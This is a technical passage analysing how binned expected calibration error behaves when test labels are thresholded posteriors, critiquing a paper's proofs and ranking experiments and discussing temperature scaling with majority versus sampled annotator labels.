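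In general, if the bin that contains τ holds a share m of the inputs, the loss is at most 2τ(1 − τ)m, which is never more than m/2. This is because A is at most τ times the share of inputs in the lower part of the bin, C is at most 1 − τ times the share in the upper part, and the smaller of these two limits is largest when they are equal. With fifteen equal-width bins, the limit on the loss is 0.0111, close to the actual loss of 0.0108. Hanada and Futami also bound the error from binning, but they assume that the gap between frequency and prediction changes smoothly with the prediction. With thresholded labels, the gap jumps from −τ to 1 − τ at the cut-off, so their bound does not apply.

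As long as no single posterior value accounts for a large share of the inputs, narrower bins therefore bring the limiting error back up to the population error. In other calibration problems, extra bins have a drawback. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, describes the trade-off for models that predict a whole distribution for a continuous outcome. If such a model is calibrated, the position of each outcome within its predicted distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. In Kipnis's example, the density of these positions departs from uniform in 50 waves. With ten bins, each would hold five complete waves, so the departures would cancel within each bin and hide an error of 0.127. Too many bins would leave so few of the 5,000 test cases in each that noise would obscure the waves. Kipnis calculates a maximum of 303 bins for a target error rate.

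When labels are thresholded, the gap between the exact posterior and the label changes sign only once, at τ, so positive and negative gaps can cancel in at most one bin. Extra bins add no noise, because all the labels in a bin on one side of τ are the same. Even with a separate bin for each case, the expected score is 0.1151, compared with 0.166 for sampled labels.

### No cancellation in the top-label version

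With τ = 0.5, the top-label error is the same for any choice of bins. The exact posterior predicts class 1 when η exceeds 0.5 and class 0 otherwise, which is also the rule that produced the label, so every prediction is correct. Accuracy is therefore 1 in each bin, and mean confidence is below 1 unless the posteriors are all 0 or 1. The differences all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel when bins are merged. In the running example, the limiting error is 0.1151 with one, five or fifteen bins.

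*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for majority labels, with any number of classes. Its oracle reports the share of annotators who chose each class. The oracle's most probable class is always the majority label, so its accuracy is perfect, but its confidence is below 1 wherever annotators disagree. On about 1,500 sentence pairs with 100 votes each, selected because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, the oracle's ECE was 0.25. Since no cancellation is possible, this equals one minus its average confidence, so the winning class received 75% of the votes on average.

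Some software descriptions do not make clear which version a function computes. Lightning AI calls its measure for two classes "top-label", but the page's worked example suggests that the function computes the binary version. The predictions are 0.25, 0.25, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75, and the labels again match a cut-off of 0.5. With two bins, both versions give 0.29, but their largest gaps differ. Sorting by class-1 probability gives a largest gap of 0.317, in the upper bin, which matches the page. Sorting by highest class probability puts all five cases in the upper bin and gives a largest gap of 0.29. Cancellation around 0.5 is therefore possible with this function's default of fifteen bins.

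### Leznik's Proposition 3 and its proof

Leznik's Proposition 3 states the general result for any cut-off and any bins. When labels are thresholded at τ, the score of the exact posterior approaches a weighted sum, over the bins, of the absolute gap between the mean posterior and the share of positive labels. This sum is positive whenever at least one bin has a nonzero gap, which is true but follows immediately because the terms are absolute values. The proof in the appendix is meant to show, without assuming a nonzero gap, that the limit is positive for every τ between 0 and 1 unless the posteriors are all 0 or 1.

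The first half of the proof correctly uses the law of large numbers to show convergence. The second half should show that the limit is positive, but it argues from a bin that contains τ, the only bin where the gap can vanish. Leznik puts two inputs in this bin, with posteriors τ − ε and τ + ε. Their mean posterior is τ and half of their labels are 1, so the gap is |τ − 0.5|. Leznik acknowledges that this is zero at τ = 0.5, which is the cut-off in all of the paper's experiments. Leznik also notes that some bin has τ in its interior for all but finitely many cut-offs. With the ten bins used in the experiments, the exceptions are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, which include 0.5.

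Other cut-offs can give a zero gap too. Suppose τ = 0.7 and the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds 18 inputs, 5 with a posterior of 0.65 and 13 with a posterior of 0.75. The posteriors sum to 3.25 + 9.75 = 13, and 13 of the labels are 1, so the gap is zero. Leznik calls such an equality a "non-generic coincidence". That is fair for an arbitrary set of posteriors, but posteriors that are symmetric about 0.5 automatically produce the equality in the middle bin when the number of equal-width bins is odd. Leznik's simulation would have produced it with five bins or fifteen.

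The binned error does not always persist, because the bin that contains τ may hold all the inputs, and their errors can then cancel. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) gives an example that can be adapted to show this. A model has confidence 0.45 on half of its inputs and is right on 5% of them. It has confidence 0.55 on the other half and is right on 95% of them. With three equal-width bins, all the inputs fall in the middle bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the binned error is zero. Now suppose that 0.45 and 0.55 are exact posteriors and the labels are thresholded at 0.5. The frequencies become 0% and 100%, but both averages stay at 0.5, so the limiting binned error is still zero even though every prediction is 0.45 away from its label. The same can happen with a continuous range of posteriors. If they are spread evenly between 0.47 and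 0.53, fifteen equal-width bins give a limiting error of zero, while the population error is 0.485, close to the 0.49 in Kumar and colleagues' construction.

The limiting error is positive if some bin lies wholly on one side of τ and contains, with positive probability, posteriors strictly between 0 and 1. If the bin lies below τ, all its labels are 0, so its gap is the mean of η in that bin. This mean is positive because η is never negative and is sometimes above zero. If the bin lies above τ, the same reasoning applies to 1 − η. The other bins cannot cancel this gap because they contribute absolute values.

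The argument also shows that the exact posterior has no persistent error only if every posterior outside the bin containing τ is exactly 0 or 1 and, inside that bin, the mean posterior equals the share of inputs with posteriors above τ. With fifteen equal-width bins and τ = 0.5, no posterior could lie between 0 and 0.467 or between 0.533 and 1. In the running example, 97.8% of the inputs have posteriors in those two ranges.

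## How do class overlap and the cut-off set the size of the error?

On thresholded labels, the population error of the exact posterior, E|η − 1[η > τ]|, equals the rate at which the rule "predict 1 when η > τ" misclassifies sampled labels. It therefore depends on how hard the two classes are to tell apart and on the cut-off. In the running example, it is 0.115 for a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.200 for a cut-off of 0.9. Both cut-offs are edges of the ten bins, so the limiting error has the same values.

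### The error as a misclassification rate

The input x = 0.25 has a posterior of 0.62. With τ = 0.5, its thresholded label is 1, so the gap between label and posterior is 0.38. The rule also predicts 1 for this input, so it would be wrong on the 38% of sampled labels that are 0.

The two numbers agree at every input. If η(x) is above τ, the thresholded label is 1 and the gap is 1 − η(x), which is also the chance that a sampled label is 0 and the rule is wrong. If η(x) is at or below τ, the gap and the chance of a mistake are both η(x). Averaging over inputs gives

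E |η(X) − 1[η(X) > τ]| = P(Y ≠ 1[η(X) > τ]),

where Y is a sampled label. The argument holds for any posterior and any distribution of inputs.

With τ = 0.5, the rule always picks the more probable class. The gap is then min(η, 1 − η), and its average is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on sampled labels. The test set contains thresholded labels instead, and the exact posterior predicts these perfectly at this cut-off. Its calibration score still equals the Bayes error for sampled labels.

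Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use the same average to estimate the Bayes error. They average min(c, 1 − c) over soft labels c, without using the inputs or training a model. If the soft labels are exact posteriors and 0.5 is a bin edge, this average equals the exact posterior's binned ECE on labels thresholded at 0.5. Their guarantee for the estimator therefore applies to the ECE too. With 95% probability, the ECE is within √(ln 40 / (8n)) of the Bayes error, which is 0.007 for 10,000 cases. The general theorem of Hanada and Futami, which applies to every model, gave 0.046.

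For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they collected several annotations per test image, grouped the ten classes into upper-body garments and dresses against everything else, and estimated a Bayes error of 3.5%. For accept-or-reject decisions at ICLR, a machine learning conference, the estimate ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. The ICLR estimate treats each decision as a random draw, with a probability computed from the reviewers' scores. If these posteriors were exact, a model that reported them would have a population calibration error of about 0.035 on thresholded clothing labels and 0.07 to 0.10 on thresholded decisions.

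Such figures depend on what the input contains. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, discuss CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A second team collected about 50 votes per image, and these imply a Bayes error above the 0.05% test error of one image model. That would be impossible if both figures referred to the same labels. The original labels came largely from the search terms used to find the full-size pictures, but the voters saw only shrunken versions. This made the voters less certain, which raised the average of min(c, 1 − c).

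Ushio and colleagues also show that calibrated soft labels are not enough to estimate the Bayes error accurately. If two equally common classes never overlap, the Bayes error is zero, but a constant soft label of 0.5 is calibrated and gives an estimate of 0.5. Zhang, Inácio and Wade (2026) prove in *The generalized underlap coefficient with an application in clustering* that adding variables never reduces the separation between groups, so with equally common classes it never raises the Bayes error. A model with more information about each case can therefore have a smaller error on thresholded labels than a model with less, even if both report the exact posterior for their inputs.

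### A formula for uniform inputs

For inputs uniform on (−3, 3) and a posterior of 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), the error has a closed form. The posterior equals τ at

t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) / k.

The gap is η below t and 1 − η above it, and the two integrals are

∫ from −3 to t of η(x) dx = [−ln(1 − τ) − ln(1 + e^(−3k))] / k,

∫ from t to 3 of (1 − η(x)) dx = [−ln τ − ln(1 + e^(−3k))] / k.

Adding them and dividing by 6, the length of the interval, gives

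error = [−ln(τ(1 − τ)) − 2 ln(1 + e^(−3k))] / (6k).

This holds for t between −3 and 3. If τ is higher than every posterior, all the labels are 0 and the error is the mean posterior, 0.5.

Leznik's second experiment tests the formula by varying k from 0.5 to 50, with τ = 0.5, ten bins and 5,000 cases.

| k | Inputs with posterior between 0.1 and 0.9 | Error from the formula | Binned ECE (Leznik) |
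|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.3278 | 0.3287 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.2149 | 0.2143 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.1151 | 0.1169 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.0462 | 0.0455 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.0231 | 0.0241 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.0046 | 0.0041 |

The standard deviation of a single run due to chance should be about 0.0005 at k = 50 and up to 0.0019 at k = 2. All six results are within about one standard deviation of the formula's value.

For large k, the error is close to 0.231/k because the width of the band of uncertain inputs around zero is proportional to 1/k, while the distribution of posteriors inside it stays the same. As k falls towards zero, every posterior approaches 0.5, and so does the error.

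At k = 0.5, the exact posterior has a higher binned calibration error than random guessing. One of Leznik's comparison models outputs a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, regardless of x. Half the labels in each of its bins are 1, so each bin's gap is the distance from its midpoint to 0.5. These gaps average 0.25 over ten bins, which is the model's limiting error for every k. Leznik's run at k = 0.5 gave 0.2555. The exact posterior's limiting error exceeds 0.25 whenever k is below about 0.81.

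Leznik explains this result by saying that thresholding produces labels that are "approximately 50/50 regardless of x". That is true of the labels overall, but at any given x the label is certain. At k = 0.5, the exact posterior classifies every label correctly. It scores badly because its probabilities stay between 0.18 and 0.82, which makes its average confidence only 0.67 while its accuracy is 1. The random model gets a better score although it is right only half the time.

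### Moving the cut-off away from 0.5

Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the label from 1 to 0 for inputs whose posterior lies between those values, and leaves all other labels alone. For each input that changes, the gap goes from 1 − η to η, a rise of 2η − 1. Lowering τ below 0.5 has the mirror-image effect, so the error is smallest at 0.5 and in general equals

Bayes error + E[ |2η − 1| × 1(η lies between 0.5 and τ) ].

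This is the standard formula for how far a classifier falls short of the best one. *Minimax convergence rates of a binary plug-in type classification procedure* (2026) uses it for classifiers that fall short because they estimate the posterior imperfectly. Here the posterior is exact, so the shortfall comes entirely from the cut-off.

In the running example, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the labels of the 11.6% of inputs whose posterior lies between those values. Their gaps rise by 0.32 on average, which adds 0.037 to the error and brings it to 0.152. A cut-off of 0.9 changes the labels of 18.3% of inputs and raises their gaps by 0.46 on average, bringing the error to 0.200. With uniform inputs, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to τ adds −ln(4τ(1 − τ))/(6k) to the error, so the effect is large when the classes overlap heavily and almost zero when k is large. At k = 50, a cut-off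 of 0.9 gives an error of 0.008.

A cut-off other than 0.5 can be sensible. *Class-Weighted Classification* (Xu, Dan and colleagues, 2020) shows that if mistakes on class 0 cases have weight q₀ and mistakes on class 1 cases have weight q₁, the rule with the lowest average weighted error predicts 1 when η exceeds q₀/(q₀ + q₁). A cut-off of 0.8 is therefore right when wrongly predicting 1 has four times the weight of wrongly predicting 0. In the running example, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces wrong predictions of 1 from 5.8% of cases to 1.8% and increases wrong predictions of 0 from 5.8% to 13.4%. With weights of 4 and 1, the average weighted error falls from 0.288 to 0.207. The calibration error still rises, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

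Xu and colleagues also bound the loss from using one cut-off when another is optimal. With equal costs, the loss is at most twice the distance between the cut-offs times the share of inputs whose posterior lies between them. For cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8, the bound is 2 × 0.3 × 0.116 = 0.069, while the actual loss is 0.037. The bound is higher because it counts every input in between as if its posterior were 0.8, whereas many are only a little above 0.5 and add little to the loss.

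With a single bin, the measured error is zero at τ = 0.5 but 0.116 at τ = 0.8, where the mean posterior is still 0.5 and only 38.4% of the labels are 1. At τ = 0.8, any other set of fixed bins gives a limit between 0.116 and 0.152.

### The same k with different amounts of overlap

Leznik's k is 2μ/s². It is unsuitable as a measure of overlap because it divides by the variance, although Leznik calls it the signal-to-noise ratio and describes it as class separation divided by within-class spread.

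Suppose that the inputs come from the two normal classes, with means ±μ and standard deviation s, instead of from the uniform distribution. By the identity above, the error at τ = 0.5 is the error rate of the rule "predict 1 when x > 0". A class 1 input falls below zero with probability Φ(−μ/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and a class 0 input falls above zero with the same probability, so the error is Φ(−μ/s). Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, give the corresponding formula for any number of dimensions, which replaces μ/s with half the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations.

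All four pairs of classes in this table have k = 2, and so exactly the same posterior curve.

| μ | s | μ/s | Posterior at x = μ | Inputs with posterior between 0.1 and 0.9 | Error at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 95% | 0.309 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 52% | 0.159 |
| 1.44 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 37% | 0.115 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.9997 | 7% | 0.023 |

The error can take any value between 0 and 0.5 while k stays at 2. The posterior curve only gives the label's probability at each x. The error is an average over x, so it also depends on how many inputs fall on the steep part of the curve.

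A change of units shows the problem most simply. If x is a length converted from centimetres to millimetres, μ and s become ten times larger and k becomes ten times smaller, but the classes overlap exactly as much as before. Theisen and colleagues prove that no invertible transformation of the inputs changes the Bayes error, and a good measure of overlap should have the same property. Changing units does not affect the ratio 2μ/s, which psychologists call d′ and statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance. For densities of any shape, *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) argues for the L1 distance, the integral of |f₁ − f₀| over all inputs, partly because every one-to-one transformation preserves it.

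The overlap can also be read off a graph as the area under both class densities. When the classes are equally common, the Bayes error is half this area, which *Data as a Lever* (2025) derives as a step in a proof about neighbouring datasets. The area is 0.317 for μ = s = 1 and 0.046 for μ = 4 and s = 2.

Comparisons by k work if something else fixes the scale. The range of x fixes it in Leznik's second experiment, where the error at τ = 0.5 depends only on k times the half-width of the range. Widening the range to (−6, 6) at k = 2 would halve the error to 0.058, as would raising k to 4. With normal inputs, k and overlap change together if either μ or s is held constant. Theisen and colleagues use this kind of control to make image datasets of adjustable difficulty. They fit a generative model to real images, then multiply the variance of its underlying normal classes, which raises the Bayes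 error. But Leznik's conclusion that binned ECE is most misleading at small k does not carry over to comparisons between, say, two medical tests with different scales, which would have to be compared by Bayes error instead.

### Were uniform inputs needed?

Leznik draws x uniformly to include more uncertain cases than normal inputs would, but normal inputs include too few only when μ/s is large. In the table, this is true of μ = 4 and s = 2 but not of μ = s = 1. The uniform design at k = 2 happens to match normal classes with μ/s = 1.2 almost exactly, in both the share of uncertain inputs and the error. Uniform inputs overstate the error of the normal problem when the classes are further apart than that, and understate it when they are closer together.

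The choice of input distribution matters more as k grows. With normal inputs and s = 1, μ is k/2 and the error is Φ(−k/2). At k = 0.5 the error is 0.401, compared with 0.328 for uniform inputs. At k = 5 it is 0.006 instead of 0.046, and at k = 10 it is about 0.0000003 instead of 0.023. So the error in the second experiment declines slowly, in proportion to 1/k, because the inputs are uniform. With normal classes that separate at constant variance, it would fall towards zero much faster.

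Both designs have as many positives as negatives. If one class is rare, the error at τ = 0.5 can be small even when the classes overlap heavily. With μ = s = 1 and 10% of cases in class 1, the posterior becomes 1/(1 + 9 exp(−2x)) and the error is 0.070, down from 0.159 with balanced classes. If the two classes are identical and one has 1% of the cases, the posterior is 0.01 everywhere, every label is 0, and the error is 0.01. Zhang and colleagues show a similar effect using three normal groups, with 98% of cases in the middle one. Moving the groups apart barely changes the Bayes error, but it raises their own separation measure, which ignores how common each group is, from 1 to its maximum of 3. A low error on thresholded labels may therefore mean only that positives are rare.

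### The top-label version at other cut-offs

At τ = 0.5, the top-label version gives the same error as the binary one, because the exact posterior's predicted class always matches the label. At any other cut-off, the predicted class still changes at η = 0.5 but the label changes at τ, so with τ = 0.8 the prediction is wrong for every input whose posterior is between 0.5 and 0.8.

Consider the inputs with confidence 0.7 in the running example. Half have a posterior of 0.7 and half have a posterior of 0.3, and all of them have the label 0. The model is wrong on the first half and right on the second, so its accuracy is 0.5 and the top-label gap is 0.2. The binary version keeps the two halves apart and finds gaps of 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. Above a confidence of 0.8 the model is always right, and the two versions agree again. The whole top-label error is therefore

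(1/3) × [ ∫ from 0 to t of (η − 0.5) dx + ∫ from t to 3 of (1 − η) dx ],

where t = ln(4)/2 = 0.693 is the input at which η = 0.8. The integrals are 0.1116 and 0.1103, so the error is 0.074, less than half of the binary version's 0.152.

Berta and colleagues split the binary calibration error into an overconfident part, from predictions where the favoured class occurs less often than the model's probability for it implies, and an underconfident part, where it occurs more often. The last column of the table gives the top-label error for the same model and labels.

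| Cut-off τ | Overconfident part | Underconfident part | Binary error | Top-label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 0.6 | 0.019 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.088 |
| 0.7 | 0.043 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.074 |
| 0.8 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
| 0.9 | 0.134 | 0.066 | 0.200 | 0.102 |

At τ = 0.5 the exact posterior counts as purely underconfident. As the cut-off rises, a growing part of its error is overconfidence. In the top-label version, underconfidence and overconfidence offset each other where they occur at the same confidence. The top-label error falls at first, to a minimum of 0.072 at τ = 0.75, and then rises. At τ = 0.8 the two parts are nearly equal, so the model's mean confidence (88.5%) almost matches its accuracy (88.4%), and the model would look calibrated to anyone who compared only those averages.

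Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes this weakness for models with many classes, explaining that checking each class separately is stricter than checking the top label because errors from different classes can no longer cancel. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) calls top-label calibration the weakest notion in use. With two classes, checking each class separately is the same as using the binary version, so the binary version is the one to compute if the labels may come from a cut-off other than 0.5.

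## Does the metric favour overconfident models?

The metric favours overconfident models when labels are thresholded at 0.5. Among models that put every input on the correct side of 0.5, making the probabilities more extreme always lowers the ten-bin score, and a model that outputs only 0 and 1 gets zero, the best possible score. Recalibrating the exact posterior on such labels pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. The effect is milder with majority labels from real annotators. Neural networks are often overconfident even relative to majority labels, so recalibrating on those labels usually helps, but it doesn't reduce their confidence enough.

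### How the score changes with confidence

To vary confidence in the running example and nothing else, take the models

f_c(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2cx)).

The exact posterior has c = 1. Models with larger c are overconfident and models with smaller c are underconfident. All of them predict class 1 exactly when x is positive, so they classify every thresholded label correctly. The bin edge at 0.5 again prevents cancellation, so the limiting error is the average of 1 − f_c over positive x:

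(1/3) ∫₀³ dx / (1 + exp(2cx)) = (ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−6c))) / (6c).

With sampled labels, f_c is too high at every positive x if c is above 1, and too low if c is below 1. The limiting error with these labels is the difference between the formula's value at c and its value at 1.

| c | Limiting error, thresholded labels | Limiting error, sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.253 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0 |
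| 2 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| c → ∞ | 0 | 0.115 |

Raising c lowers 1 − f_c at every positive x, so the error on thresholded labels keeps falling and no finite c is best. For c ≥ 1 the error is close to 0.116/c, so doubling c roughly halves it. The exact posterior scores 0 on labels sampled from it and 0.115 on thresholded labels, while the all-or-nothing classifier scores the reverse.

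This does not depend on the logistic curve or on uniform inputs. In *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*, Khandale (2026) multiplies the logits of any two-class classifier, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) of its predictions, by a positive number. As that number grows from zero, the average of min(p, 1 − p) over the rescaled predictions falls steadily from 1/2 to 0, provided the classifier almost never outputs exactly 0.5. Khandale studies this average as an estimate of the Bayes error, but if 0.5 is a bin edge, it is also the classifier's limiting calibration error on labels that match its own decisions.

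In eight image tasks, rescaling the logits changed the average by factors of 56 to 980 without changing any decisions. For animals against artefacts in CIFAR-10, the average ranged from 0.0015 to 0.19 while the test error stayed at 1.45%. On the actual test labels, binned ECE was lowest when the logits were divided by about 1.25. The classifiers get some of these labels wrong, and high confidence in those wrong predictions raises binned ECE.

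### Leznik's ranking experiments

Leznik compares five models in the running example. The errors below are averages over 500 test sets of 10,000 cases each. For the last column, Leznik replaces each label with its posterior to get the value that the score on sampled labels approaches.

| Model | Output | Error, thresholded labels | Error, posteriors as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, exact posterior | η(x) | 0.115 | 0 |
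| B, overconfident | f_c with c = 3 | 0.039 | 0.077 |
| C, underconfident | f_c with c = 0.4 | 0.253 | 0.138 |
| D, biased | η(x) + 0.15, at most 1 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
| E, random | uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The first experiment uses one test set of 5,000 cases. The exact posterior scores 0.1159 and the overconfident model 0.0401. The paper describes this as a 29-fold difference, but the ratio is 2.9, and the scaling formula gives 3.0. Model C ranks last, below random guessing, although it classifies every case correctly.

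The third experiment uses 1,000 test sets of 1,000 cases to measure how often the score ranks each pair of models correctly. At k = 2, B ranked ahead of A in all 1,000 test sets. This result was certain because both scores are plain averages of the distance between prediction and label, and B is closer to the label at every x except zero. The same holds for every k. Leznik writes in the caption that ECE recovers the correct ranking at k = 50, but in the table below it B still has the lower ECE, at 0.0013 compared with 0.0041 for A.

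The overall ranking accuracies, which give the share of the ten pairs that a metric orders correctly, are less reliable. The best-known figure is 40% for ECE at k = 0.5. A pair counts as correct if it matches an assumed order of A first, then B and C roughly tied, then D, then E. At k = 2, Leznik's own metric puts D ahead of C, with errors of 0.097 for D and 0.138 for C. The paper says these errors are too similar to separate with 1,000 cases, but they differ by about 15 standard deviations and the metric ranks D ahead in every replication, so the assumed order is wrong.

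Using the order given by Leznik's metric raises ECE's accuracy at k = 2 and lowers it at k = 0.5. At k = 2, ECE now gets the pair C and D right, which raises its accuracy from about 80% to 90%. One of the printed figures behind this also looks wrong. According to that figure, ECE ranks C above random guessing 96% of the time, but the reported means and standard deviations imply slightly under half, which would make the accuracy about 85%. At k = 0.5, the order becomes A, C, D, B, E. Going by the mean scores, ECE then gets only two pairs right, A over C and B over E, so the 40% was too high.

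### What temperature scaling does with thresholded labels

Temperature scaling is the most common way to recalibrate a neural network. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged. We choose the T that minimises the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the label), on held-out data. We write β for 1/T, so β above 1 makes a model more confident. In the running example, the exact posterior has logit 2x, and multiplying this logit by β gives the model f_c with c = β.

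When labels are thresholded at 0.5, this model's log loss is about 0.137/β for β ≥ 1. The loss keeps falling as β rises, so no finite β minimises it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove the general result in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. There is a single best β if the model misclassifies at least one held-out case. Otherwise, the loss falls with every increase in β, and the best temperature is effectively zero.

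A derivation by Guo and colleagues helps to explain the pull towards certainty. They show that temperature scaling gives the most uncertain probabilities for which the average logit of the labelled class equals the average logit expected under those probabilities. When the labelled class always has the higher logit, any doubt makes the expected average too low, so only complete certainty meets the condition.

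According to Mattei and Loureiro, a model may make no errors on the held-out set either because the label is a fixed function of the input or because the set is too small. They regard full certainty as the right correction in the first case. Thresholded labels are a fixed function of the input, so by this reasoning the exact posterior should become 0 or 1. That correction is right for predicting the thresholded label but wrong for reporting η(x).

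For small held-out sets they suggest requiring β ≤ 1, so that recalibration can never raise confidence. In the running example this would leave both the exact posterior and model B unchanged, even though B's logits are three times too large and sampled labels would give β = 1/3.

With a cut-off above 0.5, the exact posterior misclassifies the inputs between 0 and t, the point where η equals the cut-off, so the best β is finite. Apart from a small correction for the ends of the range, the log loss is

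[βt² + π²/(12β)] / 6.

The first term penalises confidence on misclassified inputs, and the second penalises uncertainty on all inputs. Their sum is smallest at β = π/(2√3 t), or about 0.907/t. The table includes the correction for the ends.

| Cut-off τ | Inputs misclassified | Fitted β | Error on sampled labels after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | no finite value | 0.115 |
| 0.6 | 3.4% | 4.5 | 0.089 |
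| 0.7 | 7.1% | 2.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.8 | 11.6% | 1.31 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 18.3% | 0.80 | 0.027 |

The error on sampled labels was zero before each of these fits. Temperature scaling makes the exact posterior overconfident for cut-offs up to about 0.86 and underconfident for higher ones. At a cut-off of about 0.86, the posterior misclassifies 15% of the inputs.

### An example where recalibration backfires

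In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) study the same problem with majority labels. They compute the top-label calibration error in fifteen bins, once against the majority label and once against labels sampled from the annotators' votes, averaging over 100 draws per item.

Their opening example has three clusters of points in the plane. Points in the left cluster always belong to class 0 and points in the right cluster to class 2. In the middle cluster, an annotator would choose class 1 with probability 0.7 and class 2 with probability 0.3, so the majority label is always 1. They trained a small network on majority labels, then recalibrated it on held-out majority labels using temperature scaling, Platt scaling (which fits a weight and an offset for each class's logit) and histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy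 observed in its bin).

| Recalibration | Error against majority labels | Error against sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three methods improve the score that a practitioner with majority labels would see, but worsen the score against sampled labels. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which multiplies the logits by 1.6 and so makes the predictions more confident. If the clusters are equally common, a model certain of the majority label everywhere would have an error of 0.3/3 = 10% against sampled labels. The recalibrated networks are close to 10%, and their remaining error is concentrated in the middle cluster.

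### Why votes give a higher temperature

Tao and colleagues support the example with two propositions. In one, they assume a group of ambiguous items with the same majority class, and a model that already gives this class a higher probability than the annotators do. Under these assumptions, fitting the temperature to majority labels gives a lower value than fitting it to the annotators' votes.

The conclusion holds more widely than that. For a single item, replacing the majority label with the votes adds to the log loss

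β × (logit of the majority class − average logit weighted by the votes).

If the model's top class is the majority class and the votes are split, the bracket is positive, so the extra term grows with β. Including the term therefore lowers the best β and raises the best temperature, even if the model is less confident than the annotators. The temperature fitted to majority labels can be above or below 1, depending on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident relative to those labels.

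The other proposition is that, for single items, the gap between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who agree with it does not shrink as disagreement rises, even after recalibration on majority labels. This follows almost directly from the assumptions that the model is equally confident at every level of disagreement and that the majority's share falls as disagreement rises. According to the appendix, models may be less confident on harder items, which would make the result conservative. The opposite would be true, because lower confidence on disputed items would be closer to the share of annotators who agree with the model.

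In their data the gap did rise for the image models, from about 2% on nearly unanimous items to about 18% on the most disputed ones. For a language model it was between 19% and 25% throughout. Neither proposition is about binned ECE.

### Results with real annotators

Two of the four datasets in the paper have real votes. CIFAR-10H, which Ushio and colleagues discussed, contains human votes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. ChaosNLI contains 100 votes for each of 3,113 sentence pairs, on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Tao and colleagues used half of each dataset for recalibration and the other for testing. All the errors below are measured against sampled labels.

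| Data and model | Before | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to one vote per item | Fitted to all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.51% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.81% | 0.85% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 2.82% | 3.22% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.20% | 3.45% |

Temperature scaling on majority labels made none of these models worse. It lowered the error slightly on CIFAR-10H and by more than half on ChaosNLI. These networks were already overconfident relative to majority labels, so fitting lowered their confidence. The ResNet-50's fitted temperature was 2.03, compared with 3.18 when fitted to all votes. Fitting to majority labels therefore moved the temperature in the right direction but not far enough, while in the three-cluster example it moved the temperature in the wrong direction.

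More flexible methods did not make up for the wrong labels. On the ResNet-50, choosing a separate temperature for each image gave an error of 4.40%, and using a full matrix of weights gave 4.46%, both slightly worse than a single temperature. Fitting the matrix method to the votes instead reduced its error to 1.25%.

Recalibrating with one randomly chosen vote per item worked about as well as using all the votes. The expected log loss is the same in both cases because the chosen vote is a random sample from the full set. Sampling adds noise, but this hardly matters with thousands of items and only one parameter to fit. Over five repetitions on the ResNet-50, the error was 1.53% with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. A dataset with one label per item can therefore be good enough for recalibration, as long as each label comes from a randomly chosen annotator and not from a vote among annotators.

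Tao and colleagues also propose a method for when only majority labels are available. Before fitting the temperature, it moves some probability from the majority label to the other classes. The amount moved is one minus the model's average confidence in the majority label. This method lowered the ResNet-50's error to 1.57%. But the amount comes from the model being corrected and contains no information about the annotators. If a model were certain of every majority label, the method would move no probability. On one of the skin-lesion models, the method only reduced the error from 17.0% to 15.5%, while fitting to the votes reduced it to 7.1%.

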